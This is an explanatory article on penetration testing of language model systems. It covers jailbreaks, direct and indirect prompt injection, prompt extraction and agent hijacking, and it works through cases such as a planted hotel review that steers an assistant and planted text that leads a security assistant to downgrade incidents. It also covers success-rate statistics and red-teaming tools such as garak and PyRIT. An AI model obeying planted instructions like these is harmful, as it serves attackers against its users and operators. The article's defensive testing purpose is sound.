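# Penetration testing of language model systems: methods, tools and what the results show

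## What a penetration test of a language model system is

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission, in which testers use the methods of real attackers to look for ways past its defences. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) described the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when the targets were networks, servers and web applications. Much of that account still holds, but the targets have changed. Companies now build search tools, coding assistants and customer services around language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An outsider can sometimes change what such a system does by writing to it in ordinary language.

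In the tests described below, the language model system is the target, whether the attacker is a person or a program. A large related literature uses language models as attackers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, most of them on agents that probe and break into other software.

### The parts of a target system

A deployed system, such as a hotel's booking assistant, combines a model with other software. The model usually comes from another company, which trained it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. The hotel's developers write a system prompt, which instructs the model to be brief, discuss only this hotel and never quote staff rates. The software places this prompt before all other text. When a guest types a question, the software searches the hotel's documents and guest reviews for relevant passages and adds them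 to the text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It then sends the whole text to the model.

The model may return an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up or cancel a reservation. If it returns a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A system that repeats this loop until it has finished a task is an agent. Filters may check the guest's incoming message and the outgoing answer. The filter is often itself a language model, and NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that such a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

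The target system consists of the model, instructions, filters, retrieved documents, tools and surrounding software, as tested. Testing the model alone would miss many risks, because different organisations build different parts. A weakness in the model passes down to every application that uses it, and a hotel, for example, adds risks of its own when it connects the model to guest records.

By the time the model runs, though, the system prompt, the guest's question, the reviews and the tool results have become one long string of text. Developers can label the pieces, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions priority, but nothing in the mechanism enforces the distinction between them. Older software can enforce it. A programmer can tell a database which part of a query is the command and which part is only a value, and the database will never execute the value.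 A language model has no equivalent setting, since it computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it.

NIST compares this flaw with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees about the cause but considers the comparison dangerous. He argues that SQL injection has a complete remedy and that there is a good chance prompt injection never will. If he is right, testers should not expect to certify that prompt injection is impossible, and the useful findings are how often it works, how much effort it takes and what the attacker gains.

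### The basic attacks

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, if a homework tutor is not allowed to give answers, a student might get one by asking for a story in which the hero solves the exercise.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from a source with no authority to give it. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a guest tells a hotel's assistant to forget its rules and reply only in rhyme, and the assistant does so, although guests may only ask questions, not change the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the system reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. For example, someone writes in a hotel review that assistants must always recommend the pancakes, and the assistant then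 recommends them to every guest.

Data leakage is the disclosure of information that the person asking should not see, as when the hotel assistant recites its system prompt, including the staff rates. NIST calls that particular case prompt extraction and cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some pairings of model and dataset. Tool misuse is the use of a legitimate tool for a purpose that the operator or user did not want. For example, a line in an incoming email leads a calendar assistant to move Tuesday's lunch to Wednesday.

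These names overlap. NIST classes a jailbreak as a form of direct attack by the user, but notes that attackers can plant the same techniques in a document. Injection is a method of attack, while leakage and tool misuse are possible results, so one incident can involve all three. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection against an agent "agent hijacking". Its examples include sending out a user's private data and downloading and running malicious code.

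Security specialists recognise this as a confused deputy, an old pattern in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. David C advises designers to assume that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. The damage can look ordinary. In one scenario from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A planted marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees no sign that anything went wrong.

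### Tests, scans, benchmarks and red teams

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses. In conventional security, the scanner identifies the software on a machine and compares it with a database of recorded flaws. Scarfone and colleagues draw the line at exploitation: a scanner checks whether a flaw may be present, and a penetration test uses the flaw to confirm it. Scanners also raise many false alarms, and they rate each weakness separately, so they can miss several minor ones that add up to a serious one. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, make the same distinction between an inventory of possible weaknesses and evidence that an adversary can get something out of them. (They would also count as "penetration" behaviour that defeats the system's purpose without any break-in to the servers.)

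The line between scanning and penetration testing is harder to draw for language models. The closest equivalent to a scanner is a tool that sends a standard set of probes, each a packaged test carrying one kind of attack, and a probe that draws out a forbidden answer has already exploited the weakness. In a penetration test, the tester also checks what an attacker could do next. For example, if the hotel assistant obeys instructions planted in a review, the tester checks whether the planted text can also trigger the cancellation tool and whether anyone notices.

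A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, usually public, that lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. HarmBench and JailbreakBench test jailbreaks, and AgentDojo tests injections that arrive through an agent's tools. Fixed test cases make a benchmark repeatable, but they also become outdated. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded, resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier evaluations much better than its predecessor. A benchmark made of those attacks would have shown only this improvement, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model.

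Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws, including unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse. This is broader than a penetration test, which starts from a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For example, a red team might test whether a chatbot gives poor advice to a distressed user, which involves no attacker. However, many papers that describe "automated red teaming" report an automated search for jailbreaks, which could also be part of a penetration test.

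### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much a tester knows about the target affects what the results mean. In black-box testing, the tester has little or no inside knowledge and works through the same interfaces as any user. In white-box testing, the tester knows everything, including the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers produced by training) and, in NIST's definition, the defences. Few attackers know this much, but NIST explains that the purpose is to test against the worst case. Grey-box testing falls between the two.

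A single label can obscure differences in a tester's access to the parts of a deployed system. The hotel's own testers may be able to read the system prompt, the filter rules and the source code of every tool, yet have no more access to the model than a paying customer of the company that hosts it. Query access also varies, since some services return the probabilities behind each word and others return only the text. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran falls in the grey-box range. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but did not see the full definitions of the agent's tools. The organisers point out that real attackers would usually know less, so they treat their results as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

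### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a test's outcome is the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of tries. A judge, meaning whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, counts the successes. The rate depends on what counts as a try. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the typical meaning as the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, and adds that the definition varies between studies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common definition as the share of goals reached, where a goal counts as reached if any one of the attempts at it succeeded.

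The two can differ enormously. Suppose testers run ten test cases against each of two hotel assistants, twenty times per case, and ten of the 200 attempts against each assistant succeed.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ten successes fall | all in one case | one in each case |
| Success rate per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate per test case | 10% | 100% |

The first assistant has one serious vulnerability, while the second fails every test case at least once in twenty tries. Their rates per attempt are the same, so they look equally secure by that measure alone.

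A simple formula links the two rates under ideal conditions. If each attempt at a case succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. They also note that the formula may not hold for attacks that learn from earlier failures, or across requests of unequal difficulty. The two hotel assistants show the effect of unequal difficulty. If every attempt on every case had a 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would break about 64% of cases, but neither assistant comes close to that figure.

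Real tests show the same gap. In the competition, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants broke all 13 models. Participants tried attacks out before asking for a verdict and submitted only 67,634 of the attempts for judging, so the success rate per submission was nearly 13%. In CAISI's hijacking evaluation, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the evaluators repeated the attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

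Both rates are useful. Success per attempt helps estimate how much time and money an attacker would need, and success per test case shows how often a patient attacker eventually gets in. But a percentage means almost nothing unless the report also states whether it counts attempts or test cases, who or what judged success, and the attempt budget, which is the number of queries (or the time or money) the tester could use on each case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger, rest on comparing unlike quantities.

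### From scope to rating

Common Criteria is the long-established international scheme for evaluating the security of conventional IT products. Independent laboratories examine a product against a written statement of its security claims, and the certificate applies only to the exact version and configuration they tested. The scheme's AVA_VAN scale grades how hard evaluators search for weaknesses, according to the effort an attacker would need. The same scale is useful for judging the depth of tests on language models.

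A penetration test of a language model system involves five kinds of work. First, the testers agree with the owner which parts of the system they may attack, which attacker they are imitating and how many attempts they may make. They then generate attacks, either by taking them from a stock library or by revising each attempt based on the system's last answer. Next, they judge which attempts succeeded, using a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. A success often reveals something new to attack, so they return to generating attacks. They then infer what the results imply about untried inputs, which include nearly every possible input if the system accepts any text. Last, they rate each weakness by the harm it allows and the effort needed to exploit it, so that the owner can decide what to fix first.

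## Setting the scope, access and rules of a test

NIST's 2008 guide divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and rules, and no attacks take place. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and look for likely weaknesses. During the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses, and they often return to discovery because of what they learn. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases.

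ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists five phases of a test: information gathering, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, pivoting and exfiltration, and reporting. Pivoting means using initial access to get further into the system, and exfiltration means taking data out. For the hotel assistant, a tester might first find out which documents and tools the model can reach, then notice that the documents include guest reviews. Exploitation would be getting the assistant to obey a harmless instruction in a review, and pivoting would be getting from there to the cancellation tool. The specification covers the later phases only briefly, with a few lines on exploitation and nothing on reporting, because its main aim is to help developers prepare for a Common Criteria evaluation.

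In the specification, ETSI expects a penetration test without limits to break or bypass at least one security function. That expectation concerns IT products in general, and it seems at least as reasonable for a system that accepts any text. So an owner who hears that testers broke a language model system learns very little without knowing what limits the plan set.

### Permission and limits

NIST says the plan should settle five matters: what the test covers, who may carry it out, the practical arrangements, the handling of sensitive data, and the response if something goes wrong. The plan lists the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation can't risk losing. It states unambiguously which actions are forbidden. If part of the target runs on another organisation's network, that organisation usually also has to consent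 in writing.

The consent rule affects most applications built on language models. The hotel can't authorise anyone to attack the company that hosts its model, so the testers need to know what that company allows before they send the model a few thousand jailbreak prompts.

A list of machines is also too coarse to define the scope of a test on an agent. The testers may be free to attack the server that runs the cancellation tool, but the owner may still not want the tool to cancel real bookings. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that the authorisation state which behaviours the testers may challenge, and whether they may plant documents, create fake tickets or trigger tool calls. They warn that without these details, a test may cover only the infrastructure and miss the main ways of making the system fail.

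Some of this activity would normally break the organisation's own policies, so testers often work under rules of engagement, a document that contains the same information as the plan and also authorises those acts. NIST recommends involving lawyers in any intrusive test. The lawyers can limit the testers' liability by contract and check whether the test will expose personal data.

Owners also have to choose whether to test the live system or a copy. NIST suggests using a copy with invented data where a test could expose personal records or interrupt the service, but warns that copies usually differ from the original, so testers can miss vulnerabilities. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For the hotel, a sensible compromise is a copy that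 differs from the live system only in having fake guests and bookings.

The threat model specifies which attacker the testers imitate. In conventional testing, attackers differ mostly in network position and privileges, from an outsider with little more than an address to an insider with an employee's account. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add the attacker's ability to influence what the model reads. A member of the public who can type prompts, a stranger who controls a web page that the assistant retrieves, and an employee who can edit its knowledge base can each cause different failures.

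The tools a team brings also limit what it can test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team hired by a bank. The team needs lockpicks to test the building's doors, but they look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. Similarly, a team that brings only a library of jailbreaks will probably learn nothing about planted reviews.

### Penetration without a break-in

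Testers and owners also have to agree on what counts as success. In a conventional test this is rarely disputed, because success means obtaining an administrator's account or a file the testers shouldn't have. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this standard is too narrow for systems that contain learned models. Programmers specify how ordinary software behaves, so an attacker usually has to take control of something such as an account, process or database to change it. A learned model's behaviour depends on its current input, much of which arrives through channels the owner leaves open on purpose, so an attacker can change what the system does without compromising any server or password.

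Under one definition, penetrating a system means inducing behaviour that violates an operational objective, in a way that is feasible under an explicit threat model. The behaviour must be the kind that a learned model materially shapes, such as a summary, a ranking or a tool call. An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve even under attack. Break-ins still count, as one way of violating an objective.

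The worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for signs of an attack on their organisation. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends a severity level for each incident and proposes a response. The example is hypothetical and has no measured results, but it shows what each of the six steps in the workflow requires.

The first step is to define an objective specific enough to test, unlike "the assistant should be trustworthy". Here, the objective is that nobody may downgrade or close a high-severity incident, or leave it out of escalation, without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

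Next, the testers map the behaviour that affects this objective. The assistant can't take destructive action without human approval. But it ranks incidents, chooses which evidence to include in a summary and recommends closing cases, so it strongly influences what the analysts notice.

In the third step, the testers look for ways the attacker could influence that behaviour. The imagined attacker has no account, can't read the system prompt and can't alter the model. However, intruders leave traces such as file names, web addresses, email headers and log entries, and the assistant reads these when it investigates, so an attacker can use them to send it text.

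The fourth step is to write down what will count as failure before anyone runs the test. The authors list five failures:

- the assistant rates the incident below the threshold for escalation
- it omits relevant signs of compromise from the analyst's summary
- it recommends closing the case despite evidence of compromise
- it chooses or recommends a response without escalation when the criteria for escalation apply
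- it presents the attacker's text as authoritative evidence for lowering the severity.

In the fifth step, the testers run the scenario. For a baseline, they have the assistant process a known alert with no planted text and confirm that it recommends escalation. They then plant the text somewhere the attacker could realistically have put it and have the assistant process the same alert or an equivalent one. They repeat this many times because the output varies.

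Last, the testers report what the attacker could do, what the assistant did, which objective that violated and how often. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as a finding because it leaves all of this out.

Testers can reach one of five verdicts. They may confirm a penetration, or find a conditional one that works only with certain permissions or settings. They may find a susceptibility, where the attacker changes the assistant's behaviour without violating a defined objective, or an ordinary model failure with no feasible route for an attacker. Or they may observe no penetration, which shows only that the scenarios they tried didn't produce one.

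### Which errors count, and who decides

The definition of a penetration excludes many model errors, such as a clumsy summary, an invented detail that has no bearing on escalation, or a severity rating that an analyst merely disagrees with. It also excludes serious mistakes that happen without an attacker, for instance because the incident looks unlike anything in the training data. Without these limits, testers could present any embarrassing answer as a security flaw.

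The distinction depends on the baseline error rate. Suppose the assistant wrongly downgrades the incident in 4 of 100 runs without the planted text and in 9 of 100 runs with it. The planted text may have caused some of the failures, but a gap that small could easily be chance. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes the same difficulty in separating a model's normal errors from an attacker's work when the model is right a little over 90% of the time. Allahbakhsh and colleagues don't specify how much evidence is enough, but they suggest that this should depend on the harm as well as the frequency.

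The definition doesn't settle the case where an attacker discovers that the assistant always underrates a certain kind of intrusion and then chooses that kind. The attacker has planted no instructions, and the assistant makes the same mistake it would have made anyway. It seems right to call this a penetration, since the attacker has found a feasible route to violating the objective. But then an "ordinary" model failure may be only a failure that no attacker has yet exploited, so testers should be slow to treat it as just a quality problem.

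The failure criteria can also determine whether a result counts as a violation or a susceptibility, so two reports on the same assistant could reach different verdicts from identical transcripts. In the example, a recommendation to close the case counts as a violation even if the analyst reads it, disagrees and escalates the incident. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow for this by counting behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure. Another team could reasonably call the same result a susceptibility because the human check worked.

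It therefore matters who sets the objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that objectives should be defined before testing and admit that the choice is partly a value judgement, but they don't say whose. In a commissioned test it will usually be the owner's, since the owner signs the authorisation. The owner knows the business best but also has an interest in a clean report, and could get one by choosing objectives that the system easily meets. An owner might also overlook an objective. A hotel, for example, might include false cancellations but forget its guests' privacy.

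Conventional testing is partly protected against this because testers can fall back on established properties such as confidentiality and integrity, even if the owner doesn't mention them. Testers of language model systems would do well to treat those properties as a minimum and add the owner's objectives. They can also use the susceptibility category to report worrying behaviour that those objectives don't cover.

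### The attempt budget and the stopping rule

The attempt budget determines how rare a failure the testers can expect to see. By the formula in the previous section, they need about 300 independent attempts at a test case to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would base the number on how much the system's behaviour varies and how much damage a failure would do, and they give no standard figure.

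Testers also need to know when to stop, partly for safety. NIST's template for rules of engagement includes criteria for halting the test, instructions in case the test causes damage or a real attacker appears during it, and a procedure for resuming. Testers can also agree to stop just before an action that would do harm. Once the hotel assistant has tried to cancel a fake booking on a stranger's orders, testers would learn little more by letting it cancel real ones.

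The other reason is statistical. Testers often move on to the next test case as soon as an attack works, which saves money but can distort the success rate. Suppose that every attempt has a 5% chance of success. The testers will need 20 attempts per case on average, but they will get lucky on some cases and succeed on the first or second try. If they work out a success rate for each case (one success divided by the number of attempts) and then average those rates, the expected result is

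−*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the true chance of success per attempt. For *p* = 5% this comes to about 16%, more than three times the true rate. Dividing the total number of successes by the total number of attempts brings the figure back to about 5%, given enough cases. A reader can't tell which calculation the testers used unless they report it along with the stopping rule.

### What OWASP asks of testers

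OWASP has published several overlapping guides, and they differ in how much they actually demand. The red-teaming guide is the most general, and OWASP itself calls it an introductory primer. It tells organisations to begin with their most critical applications or those that handle sensitive data, and to test in four areas:

- the model itself
- the prompts, filters and other guardrails around it
- the wider application, including storage and connections to other software
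- the system in use, when people or other agents may try to manipulate it.

It also tells them to test again after each fix. It has much less to say about what would make a test thorough enough.

The AI Testing Guide is closer to a catalogue. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes version 1.0, which OWASP released in November 2025, as a structured method covering the application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP's test cases include runtime data extraction, resource exhaustion and plugin boundary violations. A catalogue helps testers avoid missing a whole category, and they can also use OWASP's and MITRE's risk lists to check their coverage. But a tester can cover every category while making only one weak attempt at each.

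In *AI security testing*, OWASP asks testers of agents to decide in advance which layers they will cover, how deeply and with how many test inputs, and to report anything they leave untested as a finding. It also asks them to run tests several times and report success rates instead of a single pass or fail. Single messages and long conversations need separate tests, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply after ten turns.

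The guide also has testers examine parts of the system separately to find where a failure comes from. They should bypass the model and send improper tool requests directly to the software that controls access. If only the system prompt forbids an action, nothing enforces the ban once an injection succeeds. For a system that retrieves documents, they should check whether the search returns text that the user has no right to see. If the model then doesn't use that text, the assistant's answers won't reveal the problem, but OWASP still counts it as a failure because the data has already crossed the boundary.

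OWASP's rule for the final verdict is more debatable. A test fails if the owner finds the harm unacceptably severe given how likely the attack is, but it may pass despite a successful attack if someone responds quickly to an alert. OWASP also suggests excluding, before the test, any attacks whose consequences the owner would accept. This saves effort, and businesses do have to decide which risks to accept. However, the verdict then combines what the testers measured with what the owner will tolerate. If the owner's tolerance for risk changes, or a customer's is different, the verdict is of little use without the success rates and a list of the excluded attacks.

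OWASP has also written criteria to help buyers choose a red-teaming company or tool and tell serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include attacks designed for the customer's system, results that others can reproduce, and a person who checks every severe finding. Bad signs include a stock library of jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and a focus on what the model writes even though the system can also take actions. Buyers should also ask how a provider calculates its scores and whether it shares their data with other companies.

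The criteria treat "simple" systems, such as chatbots and document search, separately from "advanced" ones that use tools or several agents. The German security firm usd objects in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. This is a good objection. The hotel assistant, for example, looks like a chatbot but can cancel a reservation. The firm also complains that OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools and too little to the websites, apps and permissions around the AI. It sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in how tools are judged. Still, *AI security testing* supports its point about the surrounding software. It tells testers of agents to combine AI red teaming with conventional application testing, because an attacker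 may get in through an ordinary web flaw.

### Testers from outside

A hired tester can negotiate for inside knowledge of the system, but rarely sees as much as a Common Criteria evaluator, who receives design documents and, at the higher assurance levels, the implementation. Independent researchers usually have only black-box access, so they have to guess what filters and instructions the system uses.

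They may also lack permission. Terms of service for major AI products commonly forbid users to bypass safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage public-interest research because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They called on companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because the companies choose who takes part.

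An honest researcher and a criminal may send the same messages, so a company that exempts anyone who claims to be doing research weakens its own defences. Published rules of engagement help because they set limits on data access and disclosure that a researcher can follow, and the company can check afterwards whether they did. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A model's developer can promise not to sue, but it can't consent on behalf of a hotel that uses the model or the guests whose records might leak.

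Researchers also need a place to report what they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of problems and protect the people who report them, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Passing reports on matters because a flaw found through the hotel's assistant may affect every other product built on the same model.

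Ordinary vulnerability disclosure can already work for flaws that look like conventional security problems. Researchers at Aim Security found one, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and documents. They reported it privately to Microsoft, which rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory of June 2025, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, describes a command injection that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. EchoLeak was easy to recognise as a security flaw because it could leak information. It's less clear that a company would assign an identifier to a finding that users can talk an assistant into giving bad advice.

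### The record

When a company fixes a hosted assistant, the old version usually disappears for everyone at once. Outsiders then can't repeat the original test and have to rely on what the testers wrote down. The company may also change the model, the instructions or the documents at any time, even without a fix.

NIST already wanted conventional testers to log every test with its time, type, tool and commands, partly so that they could defend themselves against accusations of having caused an outage. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add the details that affect a model's behaviour. Together with the points above, these suggest the following minimum:

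| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and time | A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls randomness | They affect how much the answers vary between attempts |
| System instructions and filters, with their versions | A small change to either can block an attack or let it through |
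| Retrieved documents, memory and conversation history | The model may have responded to any of them |
| Available tools and their permissions | They limit what a successful attack could do |
| Full inputs, outputs and tool calls | Others can check the verdict or apply a different standard |
| Number of attempts per case, including failures, and the stopping rule | Without them the success rate has no clear meaning |
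| Results of the baseline runs | They show how often the system fails without an attack |
| Threat model, objectives, failure criteria and anything left untested | They define what the result covers |

An outside researcher can't always fill in every row, since a company may not reveal its instructions or sampling settings. Marking these as unknown is better than leaving them out, because a later tester who gets a different result will know where to look for the reason. A complete record may contain personal data and working attacks, so the plan should also include rules for who can read it and when the testers must delete it.

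Even with a complete record, a second team shouldn't expect identical answers, but it can expect a similar success rate if nothing important has changed. NIST advises that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. For a language model system this is necessary but not enough, because a filter that recognises the recorded messages would pass the repeat test and might still miss a paraphrase. Testers should replay the original attacks and then try variations on them.

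## What automated red-teaming frameworks do

Replaying old attacks, varying them and repeating each one many times is slow by hand. Testers can automate much of this work with a framework, which is software that sends attacks to a target system, evaluates the answers and records the results.

### One test case from start to finish

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four such tools and found the same basic design in all of them. The test suite consists of pairs of an attacker, which supplies prompts, and an evaluator, which decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure. Either can be a language model or something static, such as a stored list of prompts for the attacker or a search for certain words for the evaluator. A framework needs several more parts to run these pairs, and a harmless test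 case on the hotel assistant involves all of them.

The case uses the planted review from earlier, which tells assistants to recommend the pancakes to every guest. The objective is that nothing in a review may change what the assistant tells guests.

The connector carries text between the framework and the target system. For a bare model, it needs little more than an address and an access key. For the hotel assistant, it has to log in as a fake guest, open a new conversation, ask when check-out is and wait for the answer. This attack doesn't arrive through the chat window, so the connector also has to put the review into the test copy's database. A framework whose connector reaches only the chat can't run this test.

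The source of attacks supplies the text of the review. A fixed library might contain an all-purpose planted instruction that someone wrote two years ago. A generator would instead take a description of the hotel and write a new review in the voice of a happy guest.

Transformations change the form of the attack but not its aim. The framework might produce a lower-case version of the review, a paraphrase and a French translation, which turns one attack into four.

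The conversation driver determines what happens after each answer. The simplest driver ends the conversation after one answer. Another might ask another question, or pass the answer to a second language model that writes the next message.

The judge then decides whether the attack worked. A simple rule might count any mention of pancakes as a successful attack. This works for a question about check-out, but if a guest asks about breakfast, the assistant may mention pancakes because they are on the menu, and the rule would wrongly count that as a success. The rule would also miss a real success if the French review gets the assistant to recommend crêpes. A language model acting as the judge would probably catch the crêpes, but it also makes mistakes.

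The log stores the original review, the version the framework sent, the answer and the verdict. Finally, the report adds up the verdicts. If the framework tries each of the four versions 20 times and three attempts succeed, the report may give an overall success rate of about 4%. If all three successes were in French, the rate for French reviews is 15%, which is probably more useful to the hotel.

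Four widely used frameworks have these parts under different names:

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | generator | target | provider | model provider |
| Source of attacks | probe | dataset | plugin | dataset |
| Transformation | buff | converter | strategy | solver |
| Conversation driver | probe | attack strategy (formerly orchestrator) | strategy | solver |
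| Judge | detector | scorer | grader | scorer |
| Log | run report and hit log | memory | stored results | evaluation log |

### garak and its library of probes

Garak is the closest of the four to a conventional scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. NVIDIA maintains it with outside contributors and distributes it free. Version 0.18.0, current on 5 December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Their targets include jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, toxic language and false claims.

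Each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors. Some detectors search for keywords, and others are classifiers that recognise, for example, toxic language. One detector looks up the software packages a coding assistant recommends in a public package index to check that they exist. An attacker could register an invented name and wait for people to install the malware published under it. Derczynski and colleagues warn that keyword detectors catch only the specific failure they were written for.

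To test a hosted model, the user only has to give garak the model's name and an access key, and garak then runs all its active probes. For an application such as the hotel assistant, the user also has to supply a short description of its web interface. The stock probes don't cover secrets or rules specific to the application, such as the hotel's staff rates, so the tester has to write probes for those.

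The size of the library can also give a false impression of how thoroughly it tests each category. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, usually with one to five probes in each and only one for misleading claims. A report may therefore list a category as tested when the framework tried only one kind of attack.

Garak requests five responses to each prompt by default, so a result of 840 out of 840 means that 840 responses to only 168 different prompts looked acceptable. With five tries, a prompt that works 5% of the time has only about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. Garak also marks a row as failed if even one response is bad, so the failure rate beside the mark is more informative than the mark.

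Garak can group its results by several taxonomies, including OWASP's top ten risks. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the choice of taxonomy changes the top-level results, because it changes which failures are grouped together. An owner who compares two reports should check that they use the same taxonomy, or go back to the log, which records every prompt and response.

### PyRIT, a kit for building attacks

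PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote for its own work. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) reported that the team had used it in more than 100 operations. Microsoft still owns and maintains it, with outside contributors. The current version on 4 December 2026 was 1.2.1. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* dates version 1.0.0, which reorganised the software, to 24 July 2026, and many older guides use outdated names for its parts.

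Garak users mostly choose from a list, while PyRIT users assemble an attack from components. One component, the target, is anything that can receive data, such as the system under test, a model that writes attacks, or a model that scores answers. A target can also send an email or edit a web page that the tested system will read later, which is how a tester could plant the hotel review. Converters transform the text and can work in a chain. PyRIT's memory keeps both the original and the converted text, so a tester can still understand the log when a converter has paraphrased or translated the attack.

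Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT's design on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password at each of ten increasingly well-defended levels. They wrote a custom target and custom scorers for the game, described the objective in words, and had GPT-4o write the messages based on earlier answers. The system extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4. This shows that the parts work together, but it is little evidence of how PyRIT would perform against a business application. A password is also unusually easy to score because it is either right or wrong.

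PyRIT has since become easier to use. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for the current version lists a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for manual attacks, and the original Python framework. The Microsoft *PyRIT* documentation also describes ready-made scenarios for harmful content, psychosocial risks and data leakage. Microsoft also built PyRIT into its Azure AI Foundry platform, as it announced in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025).

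The tester must provide access to the target and to any models that write or score attacks. This may be enough for a standard scenario. For the hotel, the tester would also have to write the objectives, a connector to the review database and a scorer that can distinguish a menu from a successful injection.

### Promptfoo and tests written for one application

Promptfoo users describe what their system is for and how to reach it in a configuration file, and a language model then writes attacks to match. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Webster gives the example of a personnel department's chatbot, for which the tool might generate requests for other employees' salaries. For the hotel assistant, the equivalent would be a guest asking for the details of someone else's booking. The article explains well what Promptfoo is meant to do, but it is a poor guide to garak because Webster co-founded Promptfoo.

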